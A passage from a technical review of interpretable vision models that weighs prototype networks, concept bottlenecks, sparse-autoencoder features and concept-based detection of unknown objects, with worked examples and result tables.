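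Prompt-CAM also did better than three post-hoc maps in deletion and insertion tests on birds. Its insertion score was 0.61, against 0.54 for the best of the others, and its deletion score was 0.09, against 0.13 (lower is better). However, the post-hoc maps explained a different classifier built on the same transformer, so part of the gap could come from how the two classifiers react to damaged images.

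### What the explanations cost

The table compares each model with a version that has no built-in explanation. Each cell gives accuracy without explanations, then with them.

| Model | Backbone | Birds (CUB) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | DeiT-Small | 84.3 → 84.0 | 90.1 → 88.2 |
| ProtoPFormer | DeiT-Small | 84.3 → 84.9 | 90.1 → 90.9 |
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | 84.3 → 85.4 | 90.1 → 91.8 |
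| INTR | ResNet-50 | 83.8 → 71.8 | 89.3 → 86.8 |
| Prompt-CAM | DINO | 78.6 → 71.9 | – |

ProtoViT's 1.1-point gain in accuracy on birds comes from an unfair comparison. Ma and colleagues used photographs cropped to the bird, while the baseline of 84.3% comes from Xue and colleagues, who used whole photographs. Cropping alone can help a great deal, as the camera-trap experiments showed, so it could account for the entire gain. ProtoPFormer's smaller gain is better evidence that a model can offer both explanations and higher accuracy, because Xue and colleagues ran both versions on the same images. At least for these datasets, prototypes don't have to reduce accuracy much.

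The class-query models pay more. Paul and colleagues note that INTR lost 12 points on CUB but only about 1 on another bird collection, whose photographs are tightly framed. They suspect that cluttered backgrounds and small objects cause the trouble, not the birds themselves. A field camera takes exactly that kind of picture. (INTR was 9 points *better* than ResNet-50 on fish, so the pattern is not uniform.)

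Chowdhury and colleagues call Prompt-CAM's 6.7-point loss of accuracy slight, which understates it. They also argue that some loss is unavoidable, because a model that must rely on visible local features gives up useful shortcuts. Their examples fit this account. Prompt-CAM failed on birds whose distinctive markings were hidden or badly lit, while the ordinary classifier got them right, apparently from body shape and background.

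If that is correct, one likely reason the prototype transformers keep their accuracy is that they train the whole transformer, while Prompt-CAM leaves it frozen. Another is that they still use global information. ProtoPFormer has prototypes for the whole image, and ProtoViT subtracts a summary of the whole image from every patch. When Ma and colleagues left the class token out, ProtoViT's accuracy on birds fell from 85.4% to 84.1%.

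*CARE* (2026) tries to improve on Prompt-CAM by adding a teacher network to guide training and two penalties on the attention heads. The penalties discourage heads from duplicating one another and from spreading their attention over large areas. As in Prompt-CAM, the prediction and the explanation both come from the attention of the class prompts.

### Does it look like that to a person?

A prototype network presents two image patches as similar when their feature vectors are similar. A person may see no resemblance between the patches, or may see one that did not affect the match.

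Ma and colleagues found clear cases of prototypes mixing different features when they tested what each component of ProtoViT contributed. Without the adjacency rule, one prototype matched some of its sub-parts to a least tern's beak and others to its feet, which are both thin and pointed at the scale of a single patch. Another prototype, for a pigeon guillemot's red feet, included their reflection in the water. Without the coherence penalty, prototypes combined a warbler's wing with its belly.

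These problems did not show up in accuracy, which went from 85.4% to 85.5% when both the rule and the penalty were removed. The two constraints therefore make the prototypes easier to read with almost no loss of accuracy, which answers this part of the objection well. In a small survey, people also rated ProtoViT's comparisons as clearer than ProtoPNet's, although a clear comparison can still be wrong.

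The constraints don't show which property of a patch produced the match. If the display pairs one red belly with another, most people will assume that colour produced the match, but the network may have matched the texture of the feathers or the curve of the body. Projection guarantees that the picture is real but doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Recolouring the belly, as in the oriole experiment, is the right kind of test, but it would have to cover many images and properties to be convincing.

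### Ten matches or one?

If six of a class's ten prototypes match the head, summing their scores counts the same evidence six times, and a viewer may think the evidence is stronger than it is.

Xue and colleagues saw this tendency when they varied the number of local prototypes per class. On DeiT-Small, increasing the number from 5 to 20 raised accuracy on birds only from 84.4% to 85.2%, and they report that the additional prototypes were highly similar to one another. Chowdhury and colleagues criticize several prototype models for the same repetition, based on the highest-ranked parts for a photograph of a lazuli bunting. This is weak evidence because one image can't show how common the repetition is.

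Most designs now include a way to discourage duplicate parts. ProtoPFormer pushes the centres of a class's prototypes apart, ProtoViT penalises prototypes of the same class for pointing in similar directions, and CARE does something similar for attention heads. But prototypes can have quite different vectors and still respond to the same part of the bird. A more direct check would be to cover the bird's head in many photographs and count how many of the supposedly separate matches weaken.

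### Does the patch contain the evidence?

Token mixing can make the explanations from both families of models unreliable, whether they draw boxes around patches or colour them. Prompt-CAM faces the same risk because it keeps the transformer that mixes the tokens frozen. It can use DINOv2, in which Darcet and colleagues found that some tokens over patches with little detail stored information about the whole image.

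Ma and colleagues tested ProtoViT with a benchmark designed for this problem. The benchmark uses the model's gradients to make adversarial changes to the image, then measures how far each prototype's matched region moves and how much its score changes. The comparison models all use ResNet-34, a convolutional network. TesNet and ProtoPool are successors of ProtoPNet.

| Model | Change in location | Change in score | Accuracy before → after |
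|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| ProtoViT | 21.7% | 2.9% | 85.4 → 82.8 |

ProtoViT's scores and accuracy were the most stable. Its matched regions moved more than TesNet's but less than the others'. The paper includes a fourth convolutional model, ProtoTree, but five of its six figures are identical to ProtoPNet's, which looks like a copying error. Ma and colleagues conclude that transformers are no worse than convolutional networks here, and add that each position in a deep convolutional network can also depend on the whole image.

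This counters the claim that transformers are uniquely unsuited to explanation by parts, but the explanations are still faulty in both kinds of network. Adversarial changes are a severe test, though, and ordinary variation between photographs would presumably move the matches less.

In the same tests, the change in location rose to 35.9% without the adjacency rule and the coherence penalty. With both in place but the class token removed, it fell to 17.8%, and accuracy dropped by the 1.3 points already mentioned. The class token, which carries information about the whole image, therefore makes ProtoViT slightly more accurate but its boxes less trustworthy. An engineer who cares mainly about the explanation might reasonably leave the token out.

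### A bird that isn't on the list

Nearly all of this evidence is closed-set, so it doesn't measure what happens when the correct answer is missing from the list.

In these models, a prototype always has a best match somewhere in the image, however poor. When Ma and colleagues covered the red belly that one prototype had matched, it matched the bird's red back instead. They present this as sensible behaviour, and it is for a known bird. But it also means that the model will always have a pair of pictures to display as an explanation, even for an unknown bird.

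Those pictures can be persuasive even when the label is wrong. ProtoViT classified a black tern as a pigeon guillemot and matched a patch showing the tern's feet to one showing the guillemot's red feet. Black terns were a known class, but ProtoViT would presumably have given a similar explanation for a seabird from an unknown class.

Suppose the model whose only classes are "cardinal" and "scarlet tanager" is given an image of a pyrrhuloxia, a mostly grey relative of the cardinal with a similar crest. Its scores might be 1.3 for the crest, 0.5 for the black face, 0.6 for the red body and 0 for the black wing. The logits are then 1.8 for "cardinal" and 0.6 for "scarlet tanager". The difference is 1.2, as it was for the real cardinal, so the softmax again gives "cardinal" a probability of 77%. The display would show the crest first because it is the best match, but the crest is also what makes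 a pyrrhuloxia easy to confuse with a cardinal.

The scores do contain a warning. The cardinal's total has fallen from 3.1 to 1.8, and its black face is nearly missing. Someone who knows the usual scores could notice this, and so could a detector that sets a threshold on the total, much as maximum logit does. This is an advantage over a relevance map, which can't mark a missing feature. But the person has to read the weak matches as well as the strong ones, and explanations usually show the strongest first. (PIP-Net, a related model, can abstain when it finds too little evidence for any class.)

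In INTR and Prompt-CAM, the attention weights of each head sum to 1, so every query always attends to some part of the image. Paul and colleagues show a misclassified painted bunting for which the correct class's query had scattered attention instead of attention concentrated on the usual features. Scattered attention might be a sign of an unfamiliar object, but in that example the researchers knew which query to inspect. An unknown species has no query of its own, so a user would see the map for the predicted class.

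The explanation also depends on the list of classes. When Paul and colleagues restricted INTR to two very similar butterfly species, its attention moved to the small wing markings that biologists use to tell them apart. This is useful if the butterfly belongs to one of those species, but if it belongs to a third, the attention map still shows only what separates the first two.

INTR isn't trained to recognize when all the classes are absent, although Paul and colleagues describe its shared vector as a test of whether each class is present in the image. Training uses a softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit, so no particular logit value comes to indicate absence. An engineer could still choose a threshold afterwards, but would have to test it on images of unknown classes, as with any other detector.

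## Concepts read from inside a transformer, tested by intervention

When a prototype network pairs two red bellies, the display doesn't show whether colour, texture or shape produced the match. A *concept* is less ambiguous because it attaches a name, such as "red belly" or "four legs", to a particular number inside the model. The name may be wrong, but researchers can test it by changing the number and observing the output.

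### Predicting through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. If $x$ is the image, $c$ a combination of concepts and $y$ the class, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

The sum covers every possible combination of concepts. The formula assumes that the image contains nothing else of use once the concepts are known.

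Take a model with one concept, "black wings", and two classes, "cardinal" and "scarlet tanager". In a shaded photograph, the model gives the bird a 30% chance of having black wings. It also gives a bird with black wings a 95% chance of being a tanager, and a bird without them a 10% chance. The probability of "scarlet tanager" is

$$0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.1=0.355$$

The model therefore answers "cardinal". A person who can see that the wings are black can set the 30% to 100%, and the answer changes to "scarlet tanager" with a probability of 95%. A relevance map has no such number to correct. (Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so models usually skip the sum and pass the concept scores to a linear layer.)

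Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck used in a real car. CW-Net, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, makes the car's planning software choose a path based on concepts such as "close to cyclist". On a test track, the car kept stopping near a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had recognised the cyclist. The concepts showed that the planner had not properly detected the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that only the emergency braking had stopped the car. This is one case from a news report, and cyclists were presumably a known class, but it is a good example of an explanation revealing a recognition failure that was not apparent from the car's behaviour.

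### Where the list of concepts comes from

Koh and colleagues, who introduced the term "concept bottleneck model" in 2020, used datasets in which people had already labelled the concepts. Such labels are slow to collect and often unreliable. In the CUB bird image dataset, one non-expert judged each attribute, and some distinctions, such as "red belly" versus "rufous belly", are hard to make.

By 2023, researchers were using language models to write the lists of concepts. For the class "cardinal", a language model might produce "red crest" and "black face". CLIP or an open-vocabulary detector can then be used to identify which training images show each concept, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

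But the language model writes its list without seeing the images. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the concepts generated for photographs of skin lesions. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that the image network may be unable to distinguish even a visible concept. Accuracy can also fall when the answer depends on concepts missing from the list, according to *Concept frustration* (2026). A list written for cats, dogs and cars would probably leave out "hooves", so the explanation for a horse could not mention them.

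### Leakage

A concept score is a number, so it can carry more information than "present" or "absent". Suppose a model scores "black wings" at 0.9 for scarlet tanagers and 0.8 for crows. Both scores mean that the wings are probably black, but the last layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is an example of *leakage*, where scores contain information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Leakage makes corrections unreliable. Someone who changes the crow's score from 0.8 to 1 to record that its wings are definitely black also makes the crow look more like a tanager.

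Replacing the concept names with nonsense can expose leakage. De Santis and colleagues applied this test, devised by others, to VLG-CBM, an existing bottleneck model, using phrases such as "bird pizza". The model still came close to an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CUB, with only one or two concepts per prediction. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and labels it only on images of those classes, so "bird pizza" had become another name for a species. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept on images of all classes, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random words.

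Leakage can also come from having too many concepts. If an image vector contains 768 numbers, 768 different weighted sums of them are usually enough to recover the whole vector, whatever the sums are named. A last layer that uses all these sums can therefore match the original classifier even if the bottleneck has learned nothing.

To limit this, De Santis and colleagues control the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC). For each image and class, they multiply every concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 3.0, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 5.0 and the target is 4.75. The two largest add up to 4.5 and the three largest to 4.8, so the count is 3. The NCC is the average of these counts.

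Real concepts outperformed random words on CUB when the NCC was between about 3 and 5. At 10 or more, the two gave similar accuracy, which suggests that the concept names no longer mattered much. Even at low NCC, random words did much better than chance, so limiting the NCC reduces leakage without eliminating it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers can look for concepts that the network has already learned instead of writing a list. Reading its neurons one at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) gives the example of a CLIP neuron that responds to both mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own, overlapping direction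 in the vector space.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It is a small network trained on the vectors of a finished model, which stays unchanged. For a token's vector $a$, it computes

$$h=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}h+b,\qquad \text{loss}=\|a-\hat a\|^2$$

The *encoder* $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores every feature in a large dictionary. The top-k step keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The *decoder* $W_{\text{dec}}$ multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds the results to produce $\hat a$, a reconstruction of the original vector. The vectors $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training reduces the loss, which is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Some SAEs have no fixed $k$ and instead set negative scores to zero and add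 a penalty for large scores to the loss.

Suppose a token has only two numbers, (3, 4.5), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore the offsets and use the same directions for the encoder, the scores are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. With $k=1$, only the third feature is kept, and the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The loss is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. The SAE approximates the token fairly well with one feature, from a dictionary with more features than the token has numbers.

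Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on a DINOv2 transformer whose tokens have 768 numbers, allowing eight active features per token. When researchers use an SAE to inspect a model, its features are a post-hoc explanation. They become part of a built-in explanation only if the model must use them to make its decision.

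### From top images to a name

An SAE produces numbered features, not named ones. To name a feature, researchers usually look for what its most activating images have in common. Suppose a feature has these activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10:

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Zebra | 10 |
| Tiger | 9 |
| Tabby cat | 9 |
| Striped shirt | 4 |
| Picket fence | 3 |
| Plain brown horse | 0 |

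The top three images alone suggest the name "striped animal", but the next two show that the feature also responds, more weakly, to any pattern of light and dark bars.

De Santis and his co-authors had GPT-4.1 name each feature from ten images that activated it and ten that did not. They chose five of the non-activating images to look as similar as possible to the activating ones, which helps rule out names that are too broad. For example, if a plain brown cat did not activate the feature in the table, that would show the feature doesn't mean "cat".

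In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) give an example of a misleading first impression. They found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. When they searched DINOv2 for an equivalent, they found a feature that also responded to their Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so they rejected the name "Brazil" for the DINOv2 feature.

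Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features, which are difficult to name for another reason. They are active across an image *except* on the object they help to classify. If such a feature helped DINOv2 recognise rabbits, the highlighted patches might all be grass, and a person would probably call it "grass". Other features, active on tokens such as the registers, tracked properties of the whole scene, like lighting or motion blur, so a highlighted patch would not reveal their meaning either.

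### Switching a feature off

A name based on example images is only a hypothesis about what the feature does. Stevens and colleagues tested such hypotheses by changing a feature and comparing the model's output before and after. They ran each token's vector through the SAE to get its features and a reconstruction, and recorded the part of the vector that the reconstruction missed. They then altered the feature, decoded the result, added the missing part back and passed the vector to the rest of the model. Adding the missing part back prevents the SAE's reconstruction error from changing the output.

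In one test, CLIP labelled a photograph "blue jay". The researchers selected the bird's wing, and the SAE returned a feature whose top images showed blue feathers. When they suppressed that feature, the label changed to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage.

Another test used DINOv2 and a linear layer that labels each patch of a scene. After the researchers suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch, the layer relabeled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", while other areas barely changed. These other areas serve as a control, because general damage to the vectors would probably have affected them too.

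These examples are convincing, but Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand in an interactive tool, and they acknowledge that finding suitable ones still takes manual exploration. They also don't report how often such tests succeed across many features and images.

Pach and colleagues raised and lowered SAE features in the image tokens that CLIP supplies to LLaVA, a multimodal language model. They set one feature to a chosen value in every token, decoded the tokens and passed them to the language model. This could insert the feature's concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it without changing the question or the language model. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also alters CLIP's features, in this case to defend against misleading text, such as the word "tiger" written across a picture of something else. It reports state-of-the-art results on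 that task.

Intervening on features avoids the grey squares that made deletion tests hard to interpret, but it can create a similar problem inside the model. Setting "parrot" to a high value in every token, including those for the sky, may produce vectors unlike any that come from a real photograph. Switching a feature off is probably safer, since most features are already zero for most tokens.

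For a linear output layer, researchers can calculate the effect exactly. Fel and colleagues used this to find which features matter for different tasks. If feature $j$ has activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, and class $y$ has weights $w_y$, the feature contributes

$$z_j\,(d_j\cdot w_y)$$

to the score for that class. With an activation of 2 and a product $d_j\cdot w_y$ of 0.5, the contribution is 1, so setting the feature to zero lowers the score by exactly 1. Classification used a wider range of features than outlining objects or estimating depth. The calculation doesn't extend to features in earlier layers, whose effects pass through attention.

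### A bottleneck built from the model's own features

De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan combined SAEs with concept bottlenecks in a method called M-CBM. It trains an SAE on a finished classifier, discards features that are almost never active, and has GPT-4.1 name the rest. For each concept, GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images as showing it or not. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the classifier's vectors, and a final linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores.

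The SAE therefore only supplies candidate concepts, and the finished model does not use its activations. De Santis and colleagues chose this design because they did not trust a feature's name to describe it accurately. Training a new score to match the name is sensible, though the score may still depend on something that often occurs with the concept instead of the concept itself.

MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* says the method restricts the model to five concepts per prediction. But in the paper, five is the NCC, which means that on average five concepts account for at least 95% of a class's score, and some predictions use more. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of five.

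| Images | Original classifier | Best earlier bottleneck tested | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

M-CBM loses 3 to 7 points compared with the original classifiers, much less than the earlier bottlenecks lose. De Santis told MIT News that uninterpretable models still perform better.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts, not counting the computing time for training. GPT-4.1 labelled images in grids of 25, because labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370. On CUB, its labels matched the human ones 69.5% of the time with grids and 74.0% with single images, though errors in the human labels lower both figures.

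Users can correct the finished model's predictions by changing the concepts it detects, as concept bottlenecks are meant to allow. The model misclassified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis. But the researchers already knew the right answer, and a doctor would have to notice the false concept without that knowledge.

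All the M-CBM results come from ResNets, so they don't show how much accuracy a vision transformer would lose. The only transformer in the comparison was CLIP's ViT-B/16, used with an earlier method that takes SAE features directly as the bottleneck. It classified 48.1% of the birds correctly at the same NCC. The difference from M-CBM may be due to CLIP's training or the method rather than the transformer design.

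### Would another SAE find the same features?

Training an SAE twice on the same vectors can produce different features. Many dictionaries reconstruct the vectors about equally well, and the random starting point influences which one training finds. "Blue feathers" might be one feature in the first run and split between "blue" and "wing" in the second. Such differences make it hard to argue that either dictionary lists *the* concepts the model uses.

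Fel and colleagues made their SAE more stable by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real token vectors, approximated by 128,000 cluster centres. This prevents the SAE from learning directions far from anything the model produces. The constraint addresses reproducibility well, but it doesn't ensure that features are named correctly.

Their own results cast doubt on whether concepts are separate directions. They suggest that a token may be a mixture of typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. On this view, a concept is a region around an example, and a dictionary of independent directions only approximates it. An intervention can still show that changing a direction affects the output, even if the model has no concept that corresponds exactly to that direction.

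### Do the names fit other images?

Pach and colleagues used a *monosemanticity score* to measure how consistent each feature is. The score compares pairs of images and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Across the CLIP layers tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. In one type of SAE, with no more features than the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73. In a survey with 1,000 questions, people chose which of two sets of images was more consistent, and their choice matched the score 79.0% of the time.

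A set of similar images can still get the wrong name. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested names on images not used to produce them. A language model proposed a name from the captions and activations of patches in five highly activating images. A language model then used that name to predict the activations in five other highly activating images and five random ones. They scored each name by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

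The researchers checked this score in a user study and compared it with the standard measures for SAEs on DINOv2, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and an ordinary vision transformer. This score did not correlate with the standard measures, which include the monosemanticity score, and those measures did not correlate with one another. A good result on a standard measure is therefore weak evidence that people can understand the features.

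Even this stricter test can miss an error in the middle of the range. In the earlier example, a program that relied on the name "striped animal" might predict 10 for the zebra, tiger and tabby, and 0 for everything else. Its predictions would correlate at 0.94 with the real activations, even though they were wrong about the shirt and the fence. A sample of top and random images would rarely contain many such cases, so testers would need to deliberately choose images from the middle of the range.

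### What the reconstruction leaves out

Fel and colleagues' SAE reconstructed just over 88% of the variation in DINOv2's vectors, so its features left out just under 12%. De Santis and colleagues measured how this kind of loss affects classification. Their ImageNet classifier kept 96.7% of its original accuracy when it used reconstructed vectors, a drop of about 2.5 percentage points.

These averages are reassuring for common objects, but may say little about rare ones. An SAE trained on ImageNet reduces its loss most by representing patterns that occur often there. Whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar animal may therefore end up in the missing part, where no feature describes it. (The next set of experiments tests whether SAE features can flag unknown objects.)

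The missing part also complicates interventions, because Stevens and colleagues add it back unchanged and it may contain information about the concept they are removing. This makes an unchanged label harder to interpret than a changed one. If the label stays the same after they switch off "blue feathers", either the model didn't need the colour or enough information about it remained elsewhere.

### One neuron, one meaning?

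On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that single neurons are much easier to interpret than people thought. Hindustan Times reported that he returned to a well-known neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed things. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

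If he is right, some apparently mixed neurons have one meaning that people had failed to spot. The low scores that Pach and colleagues gave CLIP's neurons don't rule this out. Their measure uses DINOv2 to compute how similar two images are, and the similarity between a fox and a car would probably be very low. A neuron for pointed things could therefore score badly despite having a single meaning.

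The fox-and-car neuron comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network, so it isn't evidence about vision transformers. Cammarata's larger test used GPT-2 XL, which is a transformer but processes text. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this guarantees a complete picture. A neuron may have a clear meaning alone and a different role when active with others. The same is true of SAE features. For example, "pointed" and "fur" together might count towards "fox", while "pointed" and "metal" count towards "car". Switching off only "pointed" would not reveal how the model combines them. A feature with "one main meaning" can also still have the kind of weaker responses that caused trouble for "striped animal".

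### What an intervention proves

Stevens and colleagues suppressed the "blue feathers" feature and the label changed, which shows that the feature affected the output for that photograph. A relevance map alone can't show this. But the result doesn't prove that the feature represents blue feathers. Suppressing a feature that represented jays might also have changed the label from blue jay to a similar bird. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could check whether the feature responds to blue parrots and to jays in black-and-white photographs, then repeat the intervention on those images.

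A wrong feature name can be especially misleading when the object is unfamiliar. Suppose the cat-dog-car classifier uses the "striped animal" feature as evidence for "cat", because many cats are tabbies. In a picture of a plain brown horse behind a picket fence, the fence activates the feature, and the classifier outputs "cat" with "striped animal" as a reason. Switching the feature off lowers the score for "cat", which correctly confirms that the feature contributed to the answer. But the name "striped animal" wrongly suggests that the evidence came from the horse rather than the fence.

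## Experiments that use readable concepts to detect unknown objects

If a model computes features that people can read, an engineer can look for signs of an unknown object in those features as well as in the logits. A horse might score high on "four legs" and low on "muzzle", which could trigger a rejection and explain it to a person. Several teams have built detectors on this idea, and some work well, but it is harder to tell whether it matters that people can read the features.

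### A scoring sheet with no points on it

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues designed PIP-Net, a prototype network that can leave an image unclassified. PIP-Net gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1. For each class, it multiplies these scores by the class's weights and adds up the results. The weights cannot be negative, so only parts that are present add to a class's score.

Suppose ears and whiskers are worth 5 points each to "cat", and a muzzle and paws are worth 5 points each to "dog". A photograph of a cat might have presence scores of 0.9 for ears, 0.8 for whiskers and 0 for the dog parts, which gives "cat" 8.5 points and "dog" none. A photograph of a teapot might have scores of 0.04 for ears, 0.02 for muzzle and 0 for the rest, which gives "cat" 0.2 points and "dog" 0.1. A softmax would turn the teapot's totals into 52% and 48%, which would hide that both were close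 to zero. PIP-Net classifies without a softmax, so an engineer can set a minimum number of points below which the model abstains.

Training still requires a softmax, so Nauta and colleagues first passed each total $s$ through $\log(s^2+1)$, which keeps a total of zero at zero. They avoided some standard normalisation layers because these would give points to absent parts.

PIP-Net divides each patch's probability among all the prototypes, so every patch has to match at least one. The model can still abstain, because most prototypes have no weight for any class. The version built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, has 768 possible prototypes, and the model for 37 breeds of cats and dogs uses about 172 of them. The patches of an unknown object, such as a teapot, can match the unused prototypes without adding to any breed's score, although the training doesn't guarantee that they will.

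The team trained separate models on pets, birds and cars, and tested each on the other two collections. They set a threshold for each class that accepted 95% of its known images. The table gives the resulting FPR95.

| Known classes | Unknown pets | Unknown birds | Unknown cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

These error rates are low, but all the unknown classes are very different from the known ones. A wolf would probably match the prototypes for a dog's muzzle and paws and score enough points to be classified as a dog. Nauta and colleagues didn't run any other detector on the same images, so the results don't show whether the scoring sheet is better than, for example, the maximum logit of an ordinary ConvNeXt.

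### Explaining a detector that already exists

In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that would explain a detector's decisions, without changing the detector. They used a convolutional classifier for 50 kinds of animals and five detectors, including maximum softmax, energy and Mahalanobis distance.

Their method learns a small set of directions in the classifier's features and treats each one as a concept. A second small network tries to rebuild the original features from the concept scores, and the classifier and detector then run on the rebuilt features. If their outputs hardly change, the concepts contain most of what they need. For the detector, the measure of this is *detection completeness*:

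$$\frac{\text{AUROC on rebuilt features}-0.5}{\text{AUROC on original features}-0.5}$$

Subtracting 0.5 removes the AUROC that random guessing would achieve. If a detector's AUROC falls from 90% to 80%, its completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 75%.

Choi and colleagues first tried concepts that an earlier method had learned for the classifier alone. When they rebuilt the features from these concepts to test the energy detector, the classifier kept 97.7% of its above-chance accuracy, but detection completeness was only 67.1%. Completeness was between 71.5% and 77.4% for the other four detectors. After they also trained the concepts to reproduce the detector's scores, completeness was at least 94.3% for all five detectors.

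Judging an SAE or a concept bottleneck by how much accuracy it preserves can be misleading. A set of concepts can be almost enough to name known animals and still lose much of the information that separates those animals from everything else.

The method explains a decision by comparing an image's concept scores with the average scores of correctly accepted images in the predicted class. For "collie", the two most important concepts appeared to be furry dog skin and an oval dog face. The energy detector had accepted one supposedly unknown image from a collection of place images, and its fur score was as high as a normal collie's. The picture did contain a furry dog, so this was probably the kind of test-set error that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, and the explanation made it easy to spot.

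For "dolphin", the two main concepts were dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea. Choi and colleagues consider these consistent with human intuition, but a detector that relies on waves may accept an unfamiliar animal at sea and reject a dolphin in an indoor pool. An engineer who saw this explanation would know to test both cases.

The method needs a sample of images from outside the known classes, and its training rewards concepts whose scores differ clearly between accepted and rejected images. The contrast that a user sees therefore partly reflects how the method chose its concepts. Because the explanations are post-hoc, they do not change the detector's errors.

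### From "unknown" to "unknown bird"

Instead of answering only "unknown", a system can name a broader group that the object belongs to. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection* (2018) arranges the known classes in a tree, so that an unfamiliar breed can be labeled "new dog" and an unfamiliar species "new animal". *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) does something similar with prototypes at each level of the tree. A correct "new" label removes the ambiguity of SpeciesNet's broad labels, which may only mean that the system couldn't distinguish between two known species.

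*Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy for Fine-Grained Open-Set Detection* warns that running a separate detector at each branch of a class tree, from the top down, may detect unknown classes poorly. Training also requires labelled images, and Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, reduced the number needed by having one network label images for another. With 20 labelled images per class, their system matched a fully supervised one on a collection of species photographs.

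*Learning Visual-Semantic Hierarchical Attribute Space for Interpretable Open-Set Recognition* (Xu and Xiang, 2025) presents a system that reports an unknown object's attributes as well as its broader group. It might report an unfamiliar seabird as an unknown bird with a grey body and long wings. To get the attributes, Xu and Xiang showed photographs of each known class to Qwen-VL-chat, a multimodal language model, and asked it to describe the visual features. They collected 100 descriptions per class, grouped similar ones, dropped the groups whose descriptions had the least in common, and turned each remaining group into a yes-or-no attribute. They then trained a ResNet to predict both the attributes and the class.

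Some of the raw descriptions are doubtful. For the black-footed albatross, "has a gray body" is reasonable, but "Wet and hairless nose with curved nostrils" sounds more like a description of a dog. Qwen-VL-chat was also poor at recognising the birds. When Xu and Xiang gave it the full list of species and counted only answers that were on the list, it was right 24.7% of the time.

Even so, learning the attributes usually improved detection. Xu and Xiang trained three existing methods with and without them on birds, cars and aircraft, using Vaze and colleagues' benchmark splits. They tested each method on two sets of unknown classes per dataset, which makes 18 comparisons. AUROC rose in 15 and fell in three, with changes from −1.7 to +4.4 points and an average gain of about 1.1. The gain averaged about 1.6 points on the set with the lower scores, presumably the harder unknown classes, and 0.7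 on the other. This is one of the few results here that favours near unknowns, though the gains are small and vary widely.

### SAID: comparing an image with its predicted class

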